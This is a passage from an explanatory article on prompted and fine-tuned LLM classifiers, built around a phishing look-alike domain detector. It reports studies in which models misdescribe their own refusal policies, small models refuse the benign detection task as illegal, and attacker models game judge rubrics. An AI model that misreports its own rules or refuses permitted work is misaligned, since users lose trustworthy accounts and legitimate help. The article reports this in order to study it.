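A developer can test explanations in the same way. If the detector's stated reason for its verdict on paypa1.com is the digit, the developer can replace the digit and see whether the verdict changes. The model can also propose the edit. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at suggesting edits that changed their own decisions. Prompting the models with rationales produced smaller edits that better matched human reasoning but were less likely to change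 the decision.

### Rules that models state for themselves

Researchers can also ask a model to state its rules in advance. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, April 2026) tested whether four models follow the safety rules they describe. The audit asked the models about 45 categories of potentially harmful request, with five questions covering the default response, the conditions for refusing and for complying, the effect of framing, and a one-sentence statement of the policy. A judge model then sorted each policy into a type, such as absolute refusal or refusal with exceptions.

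Mittal sent the models test requests in new conversations that didn't contain the rules they had stated, then checked whether their responses matched what those rules implied. The consistency score is the share of scorable requests where they matched, averaged over the categories.

| Model | Categories with a claimed absolute refusal | Categories with no clear policy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
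| o4-mini | 20 | 13 | 0.800 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 0 | 0.545 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 0 | 0.294 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 | 0 | 0.245 |

o4-mini's score leaves out the 13 categories for which it gave no usable policy, often because it refused to describe one. Scaling the score down for these categories reduces it to 0.568, about the same as GPT-4.1's.

In most violations, the model's stated policy was to always refuse, but it complied. DeepSeek-V3.1's stated policy was to always refuse requests for religious proselytizing, yet it complied with all ten of the basic test requests, including one for a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. Writing the post was harmless, so the mistake was in the model's description of its policy. The questions may have encouraged such mistakes, since they presented each topic as a safety matter and required precise criteria.

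The scores have other weaknesses. Mittal calls the judge external to the models under study, but it was DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the four. A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed with 86.7% of its classifications of the rules, so favouritism is unlikely to explain the results. The scoring of responses is a bigger worry. Most of the test requests were reworded versions, including misspelled and translated ones, and GPT-4.1's refusal rate fell from 67% to 23% on these. The first step in scoring looked for refusal phrases, and the published examples are all in English. If the full list is too, this step could have counted some refusals in other languages as compliance.

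These rules came from training, whereas a prompted classifier's rules are written in its prompt, so it should describe them better. But a model that can recite a rule about hyphens may still classify hyphenated names some other way.

### Reasoning when false alarms must be rare

A developer might require the model to write its reasoning before its verdict, since that reasoning could at least have influenced the verdict. But this requirement can make a classifier worse if false alarms have to be rare.

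*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared how well models with and without reasoning detect unsafe text and answers that a source document doesn't support. The study used the probability of the positive label as a score. Raising the threshold on this score reduces false alarms but increases missed cases.

Reasoning generally improved accuracy. A fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with reasoning caught 76.9% of unsafe texts at the ordinary threshold, but it also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. When Chegini and colleagues raised the threshold until at most 1% of safe texts were flagged, the model caught 13.8% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 40.0% without it.

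If the same rates applied to 10,000 new domains with 50 look-alikes among them, the ordinary threshold would produce about 1,520 false alarms and the stricter one about 100. At the stricter threshold, the detector would catch 20 of the look-alikes when it didn't use reasoning, but only 7 when it did.

The loss comes from overconfidence. In one example, a model gave a safe message a 9% probability of being unsafe, then raised it to 99% as it wrote its reasoning. If 3% of safe items get the highest possible score, the only way to reduce false alarms to 1% is to set a threshold that flags nothing. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which 99.8% of a reasoning model's scores were zero or one, and the model kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false-alarm rate.

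Asking the model how confident it is doesn't solve this. At the 1% limit, QwQ-32B's stated confidence gave an average recall of 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with it, while label probabilities gave 30.6% and 16.8%. Chegini and colleagues had more success telling the model to answer "unsafe" only when at least 90% certain, which raised the reasoning model's recall on one dataset from 21.5% to 40.1%. Across datasets, though, classifying without reasoning still did better at the 1% limit.

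One exception was QwQ-32B on questions about COVID-19. It produced few false alarms when it reasoned, and its recall at a 1% false-alarm rate was 70.6%, compared with 26.6% without reasoning. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised recall to 79.2%. A developer with labelled data can test both modes and their average at the false-alarm rate acceptable for the application.

Na found no gain from reasoning even in ordinary performance. Training the same small Llama model on the same data gave an F1 of 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. Çelebi and Penczynski likewise found that reasoning made no significant difference to GPT 5.4 once its prompt contained the full codebook. The studies of low false-alarm rates used modest-sized models, so recent frontier models may lose less recall. Reasoning is also more likely to be worth using when a rule requires a calculation.

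### What a decision record can establish

A developer can also keep a record of each decision. Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026) describes a service that classifies the company's data so that other systems can apply the right privacy controls. Field names can be ambiguous, since a field called "age" may hold a person's age or the number of seconds before a temporary file expires.

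For each item, the service returns a category, a confidence score, a trace of the evidence, and the versions of the context, rules and prompt it used. If a coded rule determined the category, the service also returns that rule's name. Coded rules handle about 85% of requests. A language model handles the rest, using roughly 400 times as much computation.

In one review, Meta's engineers used the stored trace and version numbers to reconstruct a past decision without running the language model again. The same records let an auditor check which policy was in force and what evidence the system had. They also help engineers find bad rules. The engineers run each proposed rule on realistic traffic before it can affect live decisions. One broad rule let the system classify more items automatically but made it miss more items in a sensitive category, so the engineers narrowed the rule before release.

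When a program applies a coded rule and records its name, the record identifies what caused the verdict. A language model's trace is the model's own account of its decision, with the same weaknesses as its other explanations. Version numbers prove that a rule was in the prompt, and replaying a stored trace reproduces the same account, but neither shows that the rule caused the verdict.

Meta's partial remedy is a system that removes one piece of evidence at a time and classifies the item again. If removing a single weak piece changes the verdict, the item goes to a person for review. This tests how the evidence about an item affects the verdict. A developer can test the written rules the same way, by removing one rule at a time.

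### Changing the rule and watching the verdict

In October 2026, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues ran this test on compliance classifiers in *Verdict Without the Rule*. Each of five models received a case and a rule from one of 20 areas, such as data protection or finance, and decided whether the case complied. The researchers then deleted the rule, replaced it with one from another area, or changed "must" and "shall" to "must not" and "shall not". The table shows the share of verdicts that changed.

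| Model | Rule deleted | Rule replaced | Obligations negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

The first four models were 90% to 92% accurate with the right rule. Deleting the rule changed their accuracy by less than four percentage points. Llama Guard, a model built for content safety, was 51% accurate because it answered "compliant" to almost everything.

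Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged verdict doesn't prove that a model ignored the rule. Many of the cases were easy enough to judge without it, and a model may know the relevant law from training. Two rules may also each be enough for the same verdict. For example, the name br1mvok is one edit from brimvok and has a digit in place of a letter, so deleting only one of the two rules should not change the verdict. The negated rules have the same weakness as the label-swap tests, since a rule that forbids protecting personal data looks like a mistake.

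For each of the four general-purpose models, Sadhu and colleagues found between 94 and 187 cases where deleting the rule turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. The models' verdicts followed the rule closely in these cases, partly because the researchers selected the cases by this change in verdict.

A better test, like Halterman and Keith's elephant note, edits the rule so that the right verdict changes for some items and not for others. *Jev-Guard* (2026) does this on a small scale with a model that checks the actions of AI agents. The researchers edited rules on matters such as data storage and publication, then tested 30 actions whose right label changed and 30 controls whose label didn't. One of the model's two separate outputs was right both before and after the edit on 21 of the 30 changed actions, and right on all 30 controls. The other was right on all 30 changed actions but only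 24 controls, so a test without controls would have missed its errors.

A developer can test the look-alike detector in the same way with the invented rule about names containing "garden", and can also test its explanations by asking for one each time. If the model answers False for paypa1-garden.com without the rule, then cites the rule once the developer adds it, its explanation names a rule that didn't change the answer.

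## Writing a prompt by trial and error

Welch arrived at the look-alike prompt by trial and error, and most developers work in a similar way. They write a first version, run it on some examples, read the mistakes, add or reword a line, and run it again. *LLM-as-classifier* (You, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) describes a more organised version of this loop. After each run, the team tabulates which categories the model confuses. They then tighten the definition of any category in which the model wrongly puts items from a similar one, split or rewrite vague categories, and remove those the model almost never assigns.

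Revising a prompt by trial and error usually raises its score on the examples used to test it. But the prompt may fit only those examples, the developer often can't tell which line helped, and the improvement may disappear with the next model.

### The best of twenty prompts

Suppose a developer tests a prompt on 100 randomly chosen domains, and the prompt would be right on 90% of all the domains it could ever receive. The standard error of its score is

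√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03,

or 3 percentage points, so a score of 87% or 93% would be unremarkable.

Suppose the developer tries 20 prompts, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and their errors are independent. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.87 standard errors above the mean, which is 95.6% here. An exact calculation, using whole numbers of correct answers, gives 95.2%. There is about a 69% chance that at least one prompt scores 95% or more. The developer would keep the highest-scoring prompt, but it would still classify only about 90% of new domains correctly. With 1,000 test domains, the best of the 20 would score about 91.8% on average.

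With real prompts, the best score is inflated less than this because the prompts' errors aren't independent. The 20 versions are mostly revisions of one another, and a domain that is hard for one is usually hard for the rest. If errors were independent, two prompts would differ on average on 18 of the 100 domains, with one right and the other wrong. If they differ on average on 3.6 domains, the correlation between their errors is 0.8. The expected inflation is then multiplied by √(1 − 0.8), which reduces it from 5.6 points to 2.5. Real prompts also differ in quality, so some of the best prompt's lead may be real.

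Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, measured how much scores depend on the prompt and on the question. They set up pairs of model calls in which the second call used the first one's output, wrote ten prompts for each call, and ran all 100 combinations on the same 30 questions. Differences between questions accounted for 19% to 91% of the variation in scores, depending on the task and model, while the choice of prompt for either call accounted for less than 1%.

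Patching a prompt can inflate its score more than choosing among finished prompts does, because the developer reads the individual mistakes. A developer who adds a line for each of ten misclassified domains could reach 100% on the test set without making the model more accurate on any other domain. The usual protection is held-out data, meaning labelled examples that nobody looks at while writing the prompt. In *Between the Commits* (2026), for example, researchers read 166 instructions while refining a codebook, then reported the agreement between two language models only on the other 512.

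Held-out data also becomes less useful with repeated use. You et al. recommend comparing an old and a new prompt on held-out items with McNemar's test, at the usual 5% significance threshold. A developer who tests 20 changes that have no real effect should expect about one significant difference by chance. A developer who keeps revising the prompt after each result is using the held-out set as another development set.

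### Finding the line that helped

A developer can estimate the effect of a line in the prompt by deleting it and running the rest on the same items, which is called ablation. You et al. suggest the related goal of finding the shortest prompt that keeps the score above a chosen minimum.

For most lines, though, a typical test set is too small. Tai and Li work out roughly how many items a developer needs. Suppose a line corrects an error that occurs in a share *p* of the items in a category, and causes no new errors. On *n* such items, the expected gain is *p* and its standard error is about √(*p*/*n*). To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% level, the gain has to be about 2.8 standard errors, so

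*p* / √(*p*/*n*) ≥ 2.8, which gives *n* ≥ 7.8/*p*, or about 8/*p*.

If a line about plural brand names corrects the verdict on 2% of look-alikes, the developer needs about 400 look-alikes to detect its effect. With fewer, it makes more sense to collect or invent plural names, which would show whether the line works but not how much it matters in ordinary traffic. Deleting one rule can show no effect if another rule overlaps with it, so it also helps to test each line without the others.

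Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested an automatically written prompt for logic puzzles about who is lying. They removed each of its eight main sections in turn, then tried each one alone, running every version five times. The third section stood out. It contained a statement that the puzzles always have definite answers and an instruction never to accept "unknown" prematurely.

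This instruction was false, because in some puzzles nobody can work out whether a character is lying. It still raised accuracy, because without it the model answered "unknown" too often, and usually wrongly. Melcer and colleagues traced the instruction to a step where a second language model, used as a critic, marked an answer of "unknown" as completely wrong, though it was right for one of the characters.

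A false rule like this helps only while the correct answers occur in about the same proportions as in the test set. A developer whose test set is mostly look-alikes could raise the detector's accuracy by adding the line "if in doubt, answer True". Among newly registered domains, where look-alikes are rare, the same line would mainly add false alarms. Ablation would show that the line raised the test score, but the developer would have to read the line to see why the gain wouldn't last.

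### Auditing a codebook

Tai and Li propose an audit that limits which errors a developer may respond to. It has five steps and requires two separate sets of labelled documents, one for diagnosis and one held out for the final test. They tried it with Llama 3.3 70B on the codebook for political violence in Pakistan, using 573 documents for diagnosis and 1,045 for the final test.

The first step of the audit is to find weak categories, meaning those with a clearly lower F1 than the rest or an unusually large gap between precision and recall. OTHER had the lowest F1, at 0.404. For government attacks on civilians, precision was 0.85 but recall was only 0.46. The second step is to check which categories the misclassified documents were put in. Llama had labelled 30% of the OTHER documents as ASSASSINATION.

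In the third step, a researcher reads five to ten documents from each pattern and uses the distinctions described earlier to attribute the errors to the model, the reference label, the codebook's wording or a missing criterion. The researcher plans a revision only for a wording problem that recurs in most of the documents. The fourth step is to make the planned revisions one at a time, and the fifth is to test each version on the held-out documents without using the results to plan more changes.

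Tai and Li found two problems with the codebook's wording. It defined OTHER mainly as whatever didn't fit elsewhere, with few positive conditions for using it. The definition of ASSASSINATION required deliberate targeting, but a clarification extended it to bodies found with bullet wounds or signs of torture. The revised codebook gives explicit conditions for OTHER and allows ASSASSINATION only when a report indicates that the victim was singled out.

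They didn't change the category for attacks on civilians because near-identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses had different reference labels. Someone revising the prompt by trial and error could easily have written a new rule to fit those labels.

The table shows how much F1 rose between the original codebook and the final one.

| Category | Gain on diagnosis documents | Gain on held-out documents |
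|---|---|---|
| OTHER | 0.164 | 0.106 |
| RIOT | 0.098 | 0.046 |
| ASSASSINATION | 0.065 | 0.033 |
| Macro-average of all 12 | 0.032 | 0.003 |

All four gains were smaller on the held-out documents, and the gain in the macro-average almost disappeared. The first column alone would suggest that the revisions improved the whole codebook. The held-out gain for OTHER (95% confidence interval 0.031 to 0.185) is still good evidence that Tai and Li fixed the intended problem. RIOT improved although nobody edited its entry, probably because the model stopped putting riots under OTHER. But recall for government attacks on civilians fell from 33% to 26%, apparently because of the clearer boundaries.

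The second audit covered the codebook for politicians' statements about European summits. The codebook classified statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something as DESCRIPTIVE, but elsewhere allowed speakers to claim credit for future actions. Resolving this conflict raised held-out macro-F1 from 0.651 to 0.679.

Outsiders who had only the published codebook agreed far less than the original coders did, so the text may still lack some of those coders' conventions. A higher F1 after a revision doesn't prove that the new wording is what the codebook's creators meant. Tai and Li suggest a stronger test, in which people apply both versions independently.

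### Turning training into text

In *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025) tried to give a language model some of what human annotators learn in training. New annotators usually label a few documents, compare their labels with the official ones, and remember the corrections. A prompted model retains corrections only if someone adds them to the prompt. The researchers had GPT-4o mark and categorise disease names in medical abstracts, then used its mistakes on five documents to revise the guidelines.

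GPT-4o's F1 was 0.36 with a short prompt and 0.46 with the original guidelines. It reached 0.50 when GPT-4o revised the guidelines itself and 0.58 when a human expert revised them using GPT-4o's report on the errors. The expert's revision did better mostly in telling the categories apart, since the automatic revision scored slightly higher when categories were ignored.

A later study with stronger models suggests that patching adds little to good guidelines. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) had versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek revise guidelines using ten documents, then tested the revised guidelines on 100 others. The original human guidelines raised F1 by up to 0.27, but the revisions added only 0.01 to 0.03.

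One new rule concerned diseases in lists of a patient's symptoms. On the ten documents, it reduced one kind of missed disease name from seven cases to one, but it also caused new false positives. The researchers warn that such a small sample may not contain important problems that occur in the wider collection.

### Deciding when to stop

An F1 score doesn't show a developer whether another change to the prompt is likely to help. *Where Prompting Hits the Wall*, by Liu, Gao and Shi, proposes using disagreement between models as a guide. In their system for text, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-Turbo label each item, and the system accepts the label if they agree. If they don't, GPT-4o labels the item twice, and if its two answers differ, a person decides. The escalation rate is the share of items that GPT-4o settled, leaving out those that went to a person. Three of the seven datasets also included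 images, and for those a different Qwen model replaced Qwen-Turbo.

| Dataset | Escalation rate | Macro-F1 without examples | Macro-F1 with five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (BBC) | 5.3% | 0.953 | 0.962 |
| Irony in tweets | 11.7% | 0.812 | 0.826 |
| News sections, with images | 17.5% | 0.746 | 0.779 |
| Topics of US bills | 17.9% | 0.706 | 0.724 |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 22.1% | 0.333 | 0.340 |
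| Disaster reports, with images | 22.8% | 0.745 | 0.731 |
| Climate memes | 29.2% | 0.314 | 0.468 |

The escalation rates come from the runs whose prompts had no examples but did include rules that a model had derived from labelled items. In these runs, the Spearman correlation between escalation and F1 was −0.89. This measure compares only the order of the datasets, and −1 would mean that ranking them by escalation gave the exact reverse of ranking them by F1. A correlation from seven datasets is fragile, and Liu and colleagues treat it as descriptive. The rates also depend on the prompts and on the models, which date from the GPT-4o era, so a 20% rate in another system could mean something different.

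Liu and colleagues conclude that more prompting has little to add when escalation is low and F1 is high, that better rules and examples may help when escalation is medium, and that prompting has probably reached its limit when escalation is high and F1 is low. Their results support the ordering by difficulty better than this last conclusion. Climate memes had the highest escalation rate, yet adding five examples raised F1 by 0.154, far more than on any other dataset. A single GPT-4o call with five fixed examples reached an F1 of 0.589. These numbers are noisy because the test had fewer than 200 memes, but changing the prompt still seems to help on this task.

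The study may also contain a selection effect. The final irony prompt scored 0.870 on the small subset used to compare drafts but 0.826 in the full run with five examples, though the subset may just have been easier.

Disagreement between models is still a useful early warning, because a developer can measure it without labelling a test set, but it can't reveal errors that the models share. In *Between the Commits*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Their agreement with a human on 55 instructions was lower, at 0.72 and 0.71 respectively.

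### Automatic prompt optimisers

An automatic prompt optimiser is a program that repeatedly tests and rewrites a prompt. In *Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe many of these methods as searches through possible prompts. Some write many candidates and rank them, while evolutionary methods alter and combine the best ones. Others, including the version Melcer and colleagues tested, use written feedback on the model's mistakes.

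That version starts with a simple prompt and 30 training questions. In each round, the model answers three of the questions, and a template puts each answer next to the correct one. A language model then describes how the answers should change, then how the prompt should change to improve them, and rewrites the prompt. In some runs, the program writes three new prompts, tests them on 50 other questions, and keeps the best one only if it beats the current prompt. After ten rounds, the program has used each training question once.

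Researchers call the feedback a "textual gradient", by analogy with the numerical gradients used to train neural networks. Melcer and colleagues tested the analogy by giving the optimiser wrong answers to learn from. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this did not significantly reduce accuracy on science questions, logic puzzles or arithmetic. They had enough runs to detect a large effect but could have missed a small one. They think the optimiser mostly adds general advice, such as reasoning step by step, and rarely learns from particular questions.

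If optimisers behave this way in classification, they could raise a score without learning the boundary between two categories. The evidence is indirect, because none of the three tasks depends on annotators' conventions. An optimiser designed to write classification rules might learn more from the labels.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, built a program that writes classification rules by trial and error. It starts with no rules. When a rule applies to an item but gives the wrong label, a language model proposes exceptions and rewrites the rule. When no rule applies and the default label is wrong, the model writes a new rule. The program pools all the candidate rules and chooses a small set that gives a high macro-F1 on validation data, with a penalty for each extra rule.

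One task was to predict from a discharge summary whether a patient would return to hospital. The optimiser learned a rule that predicts readmission for cancer patients who are discharged while the disease is unstable or under intensive treatment. The rule makes an exception for stable patients who haven't started cancer treatment and have no new complications. Macro-F1 was 0.597 with the learned rules, up from 0.517 with step-by-step reasoning and no rulebook.

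Each rule is applied independently, and the program stores its result for every validation item. A developer could therefore do an ablation by deleting any rule and recalculating the results without running the model again. Being able to compare rulebooks this easily also increases the selection effect. With 30 candidate rules and a limit of five per rulebook, there are more than 174,000 possible rulebooks, so the best validation score is likely to be too high and the developer needs a separate test set.

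### When optimisation helps

Zhang and colleagues compared six optimisers on four tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. Each optimiser tried about 100 prompts on 20 training questions, and the researchers tested the chosen prompt on 100 other questions. The table shows average scores over three runs.

| Task | Starting prompt | Worst optimiser | Best optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback-Bench | 82.4 | 81.4 | 83.5 |
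| HelpSteer2 | 68.0 | 69.3 | 74.8 |
| WildBench | 68.9 | 65.1 | 69.6 |
| XSum | 76.0 | 74.7 | 76.6 |

Of the 72 runs, 49% scored below the starting prompt, mostly by a small margin. Zhang and colleagues compare this failure rate to a coin flip, but results differed greatly across the four tasks. All six optimisers improved the average on HelpSteer2, so the failure rate on the other three tasks was probably higher than 49%, perhaps around 65%.

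HelpSteer2 required the model to grade answers with a rubric and return the result as JSON. Haiku could do this when asked but wrote ordinary prose by default, so a better prompt could fix an obvious problem. This fits the earlier evidence that system prompts are good at controlling the form of an answer. If a classifier already returns True or False, a better prompt can't improve it by fixing the format.

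Zhang and colleagues suggest a small test before optimising: write 10 to 20 prompts, try them on 20 held-out questions, and continue only if the best one gains more than 2 points. This worked on their four tasks, where a judge gave graded scores, but it would be a poor test for a yes-or-no classifier. If ten prompts were all 90% accurate and made independent errors, there would be a 73% chance that at least one got all 20 items right. The developer would then see a gain of up to 10 points that didn't exist.

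Optimisers can also overfit, though the evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that methods that build on the best prompts from earlier rounds scored up to 5.6 points higher on the training questions than on the test questions. The method that only writes candidates and ranks them did not overfit. Melcer and colleagues saw no overfitting after 100 rounds on 30 questions.

Other results from 2026 are also mixed. *To Write or to Automate Linguistic Prompts, That Is the Question* (Sánchez-Torrón, Akselrod and Rauchwerk, 2026) compared expert-written prompts with prompts from GEPA, an optimiser that diagnoses failures and rewrites the prompt. GEPA's prompts were competitive for translation and inserting terminology, but results varied by task. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues gave GEPA a defective starting prompt for school mathematics problems, and accuracy fell from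 23.81% to 13.50%. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) notes that revisions that improve results on one benchmark often fail to help on another.

An optimised prompt can be much more accurate and still cause problems that the score doesn't measure. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, ran three optimisers on questions that require information from several documents. Accuracy rose by 21 to 34 percentage points, but the new prompts made the model reason before it produced the required JSON. With a limit of 200 tokens, 13.9% to 47.0% of replies ended before any answer appeared. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens fixed this and increased accuracy further. A developer who uses an optimiser on a classifier should therefore score replies with the same parser and length limit that the finished program will use.

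### Removing and repairing criteria

Deleting a line can also improve a prompt, though people who patch prompts tend to add lines. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, studied rubrics for models that judge which of two answers people would prefer. They scored pairs of answers on each criterion and dropped the criteria on which the preferred answer didn't score higher often enough. For example, many pairs of answers differ in length, but people may prefer the longer one only about half the time. Dropping criteria this way, without rewriting any, raised the judges' accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%.

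A second kind of repair changes the wording of a criterion. An attacking model writes answers that should score well on the criterion while violating its purpose, and a separate model checks which ones succeed. Another model then proposes edits, such as stating when the criterion applies or what it should not reward. The program accepts an edit only if it reduces successful attacks on development data without lowering agreement between judges by more than a set amount. The share of successful attacks fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement between judges (Krippendorff's alpha) fell slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519.

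The look-alike detector could use the same kind of acceptance test. Before adding an exception for hyphenated names, the developer would check that the exception removes false alarms and that the detector still catches hyphenated fakes.

### Changing the model

A prompt refined on one model may not suit another. Tai and Li repeated their tests with Gemma 4 31B. The revisions to the Pakistan codebook, developed with Llama, also raised Gemma's held-out F1 for OTHER by 0.052. On the codebook about European summits, however, a revision based on Gemma's errors raised Gemma's F1 for shared credit by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029 and Llama's macro-F1 by 0.035. The Pakistan revisions removed gaps and contradictions that would confuse any reader, while the summit revision may have mainly corrected a tendency specific to Gemma.

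The results of automatic optimisation differed even more between models. All six of Zhang and colleagues' optimisers helped Claude Haiku on HelpSteer2, but only one helped Amazon's Nova Lite. On Feedback-Bench, one helped Haiku and four helped Nova Lite.

Prompt optimisation may also help stronger models less. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports 141 optimisation runs on eight models solving chess puzzles. Some models improved enough to change the ranking, and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite overtook two that had started ahead of it, but no optimiser raised GPT-5.6's average above its starting score. Chess puzzles have no codebook, though, and in classification a strong model could still gain from a prompt that supplies a missing convention.

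Zhang and colleagues recommend testing again after every model update. For a prompt with many patches, this means checking the existing patches as well as the total score, because a line that corrected a tendency in the previous model may cause errors in the new one.

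## What training on labelled examples adds

A developer who runs out of useful changes to a prompt can fine-tune the model instead. Welch did both, using the look-alike prompt as part of a fine-tuning setup. The paper's main result is a table of accuracy before and after that training.

### How fine-tuning works

A training example for a classifier consists of the system prompt *s*, an item *x* and the right label *y*. A program runs the model and computes a loss,

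−log *P*(*y* | *s*, *x*),

which is small when the model gives the right label a high probability. For paypa1.com, a probability of 0.6 for True gives a loss of 0.51, and a probability of 0.95 gives 0.05. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss and moves on to other examples. Anything in the item that helps predict the label will reduce the loss, whether or not a written rule mentions it.

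Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper method that Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) describe in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*. A layer of the network normally multiplies its input *z* by a matrix of weights *W*₀. LoRA freezes *W*₀ and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, *B* and *A*:

*h* = *W*₀*z* + *BAz*.

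If *W*₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, *B* is 4,096 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 4,096, so training changes only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the total in *W*₀. Developers call the added matrices an adapter. A variant called QLoRA also compresses the frozen weights, typically to 4 bits each. Welch trained a model with 14 billion parameters on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. At the usual 16 bits each, the weights alone would take 28 GB, so Welch's setup presumably compressed them too.

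Adapters are slightly less accurate than full fine-tuning in some settings. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a comparison with 10 to 20 training runs per method, in which LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples. But *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) notes that models trained with LoRA stay closer to what they learned before.

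Many developers fine-tune a much smaller network from the BERT family instead. Its final layer gives a probability for each label, so it can't refuse or return an unusable answer.

### What labels can convey

Labelled examples quickly teach a model the required answer format. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) describes training Llama and Qwen models that had previously learned only to predict text. Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to use the required format at first, but used it after 1,000 training steps. Further training added little.

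Labelled examples can also show where annotators drew the boundary between classes. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) compared trained models with Jev, a decision model that returns probabilities instead of text. One task was labelling sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative from an investor's point of view. Annotators labelled 59.5% of the development sentences neutral, but Jev gave neutral an average probability of 41.0%. Jev evidently applied the label more narrowly than the annotators did. After training on 100 labelled sentences, the small open model Qwen3.5-4B scored 8.5 points higher than Jev in macro-F1.

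Training can also move the boundary between labels the wrong way. Nimble-9B is a decision model that differs from Qwen3.5-9B only by an adapter, which its developer trained on 2,676 synthetic examples of other decisions. On the financial sentences, it called 285 of the 565 neutral ones positive, compared with 159 for Qwen3.5-9B, and its macro-F1 was 12 points lower. Iqbal and colleagues suggest that the synthetic examples reflected a different notion of positive news. They couldn't check this without the training data, but the drop in performance persisted with other prompt formats.

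The effect of unwritten conventions is harder to isolate, because a gain from training doesn't show what the model learned. Part of the gain from adding 21 examples to the promise codebook in Çelebi and Penczynski's study probably came from such conventions. A few hundred labelled examples can illustrate a convention many more times than a prompt usually does, but only if the annotators applied it consistently.

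### Accuracy before and after training

Welch started the training data with more than 500 real look-alike domains from a public website, paired with the genuine ones. ChatGPT o3-mini then generated more pairs, bringing the total to about 2,300 domains. The validation set had just over 400 domains, of which 150 were genuine. Its look-alikes were also partly synthetic, but they imitated other companies, mostly in sectors such as banking and energy.

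| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, distilled to 8B | 0% | 81% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 2% | 92% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 77% | 94% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 66% | 94% |
| Phi-4 14B | 91% | 98% |

Always answering True would score about 62% on this set, and always answering False about 38%. To score 2% with a valid answer for every domain, a model would have to tell the two kinds apart almost perfectly and then give the opposite answer. It is much more likely that most of its answers were unusable. Welch reports that the two smallest LLaMA models either didn't follow the prompt or refused, often calling the activity illegal, and that the DeepSeek model produced nonsensical analysis.

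For a test that counts unusable answers as wrong, accuracy is

share of usable answers × accuracy on the usable answers.

LLaMA 3.1 8B scored 66% before training, but Welch doesn't report how many of its answers were usable. It would get that score if it gave a usable answer for 70% of the domains and got 94% of those right, and its whole gain could then have come from learning to answer True or False. It could also have given a usable answer for every domain but separated true cases from false ones hardly better than a program that always says True.

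Phi-4's result is better evidence that training improved the model's ability to tell the classes apart, because it already scored 91% before training. Its errors on 400 domains fell from about 36 to about 8, though some of the 36 may have been unusable answers rather than wrong classifications.

The comparison is also weak evidence about the prompt's effect. Welch used the system prompt in training and reports no version without it, so the two columns compare a prompt alone with the same prompt plus training. After training, the model might have reached 98% with a one-line prompt. Two separate tests would show whether the edit-distance instruction and the seven patterns still had any effect: training with a one-line prompt, and testing the trained model with the rules deleted.

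Stopping training at 80 steps probably also made Welch's results look somewhat better, because Welch chose that point for its peak performance and describes no separate test set for the final models. Welch generated the synthetic look-alikes for training and validation in a similar way, so a model could score better by learning the kinds of misspelling ChatGPT tends to produce, but real attackers may choose different ones.

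Even 98% could be too low for a detector that checks every new domain. One of Phi-4's errors was a false alarm on duke-energy.com, the real address of Duke Energy. A single false alarm among 150 genuine domains is a rate of 0.67%. In the earlier example of 10,000 new domains with 50 look-alikes, that rate would produce about 66 false alarms. This estimate is very rough because it rests on one error, and most new domains are probably easier to clear than those of well-known companies. But Welch doesn't separate false alarms from missed look-alikes, so the table doesn't provide a better estimate.

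### Phishing addresses and machine-generated domains

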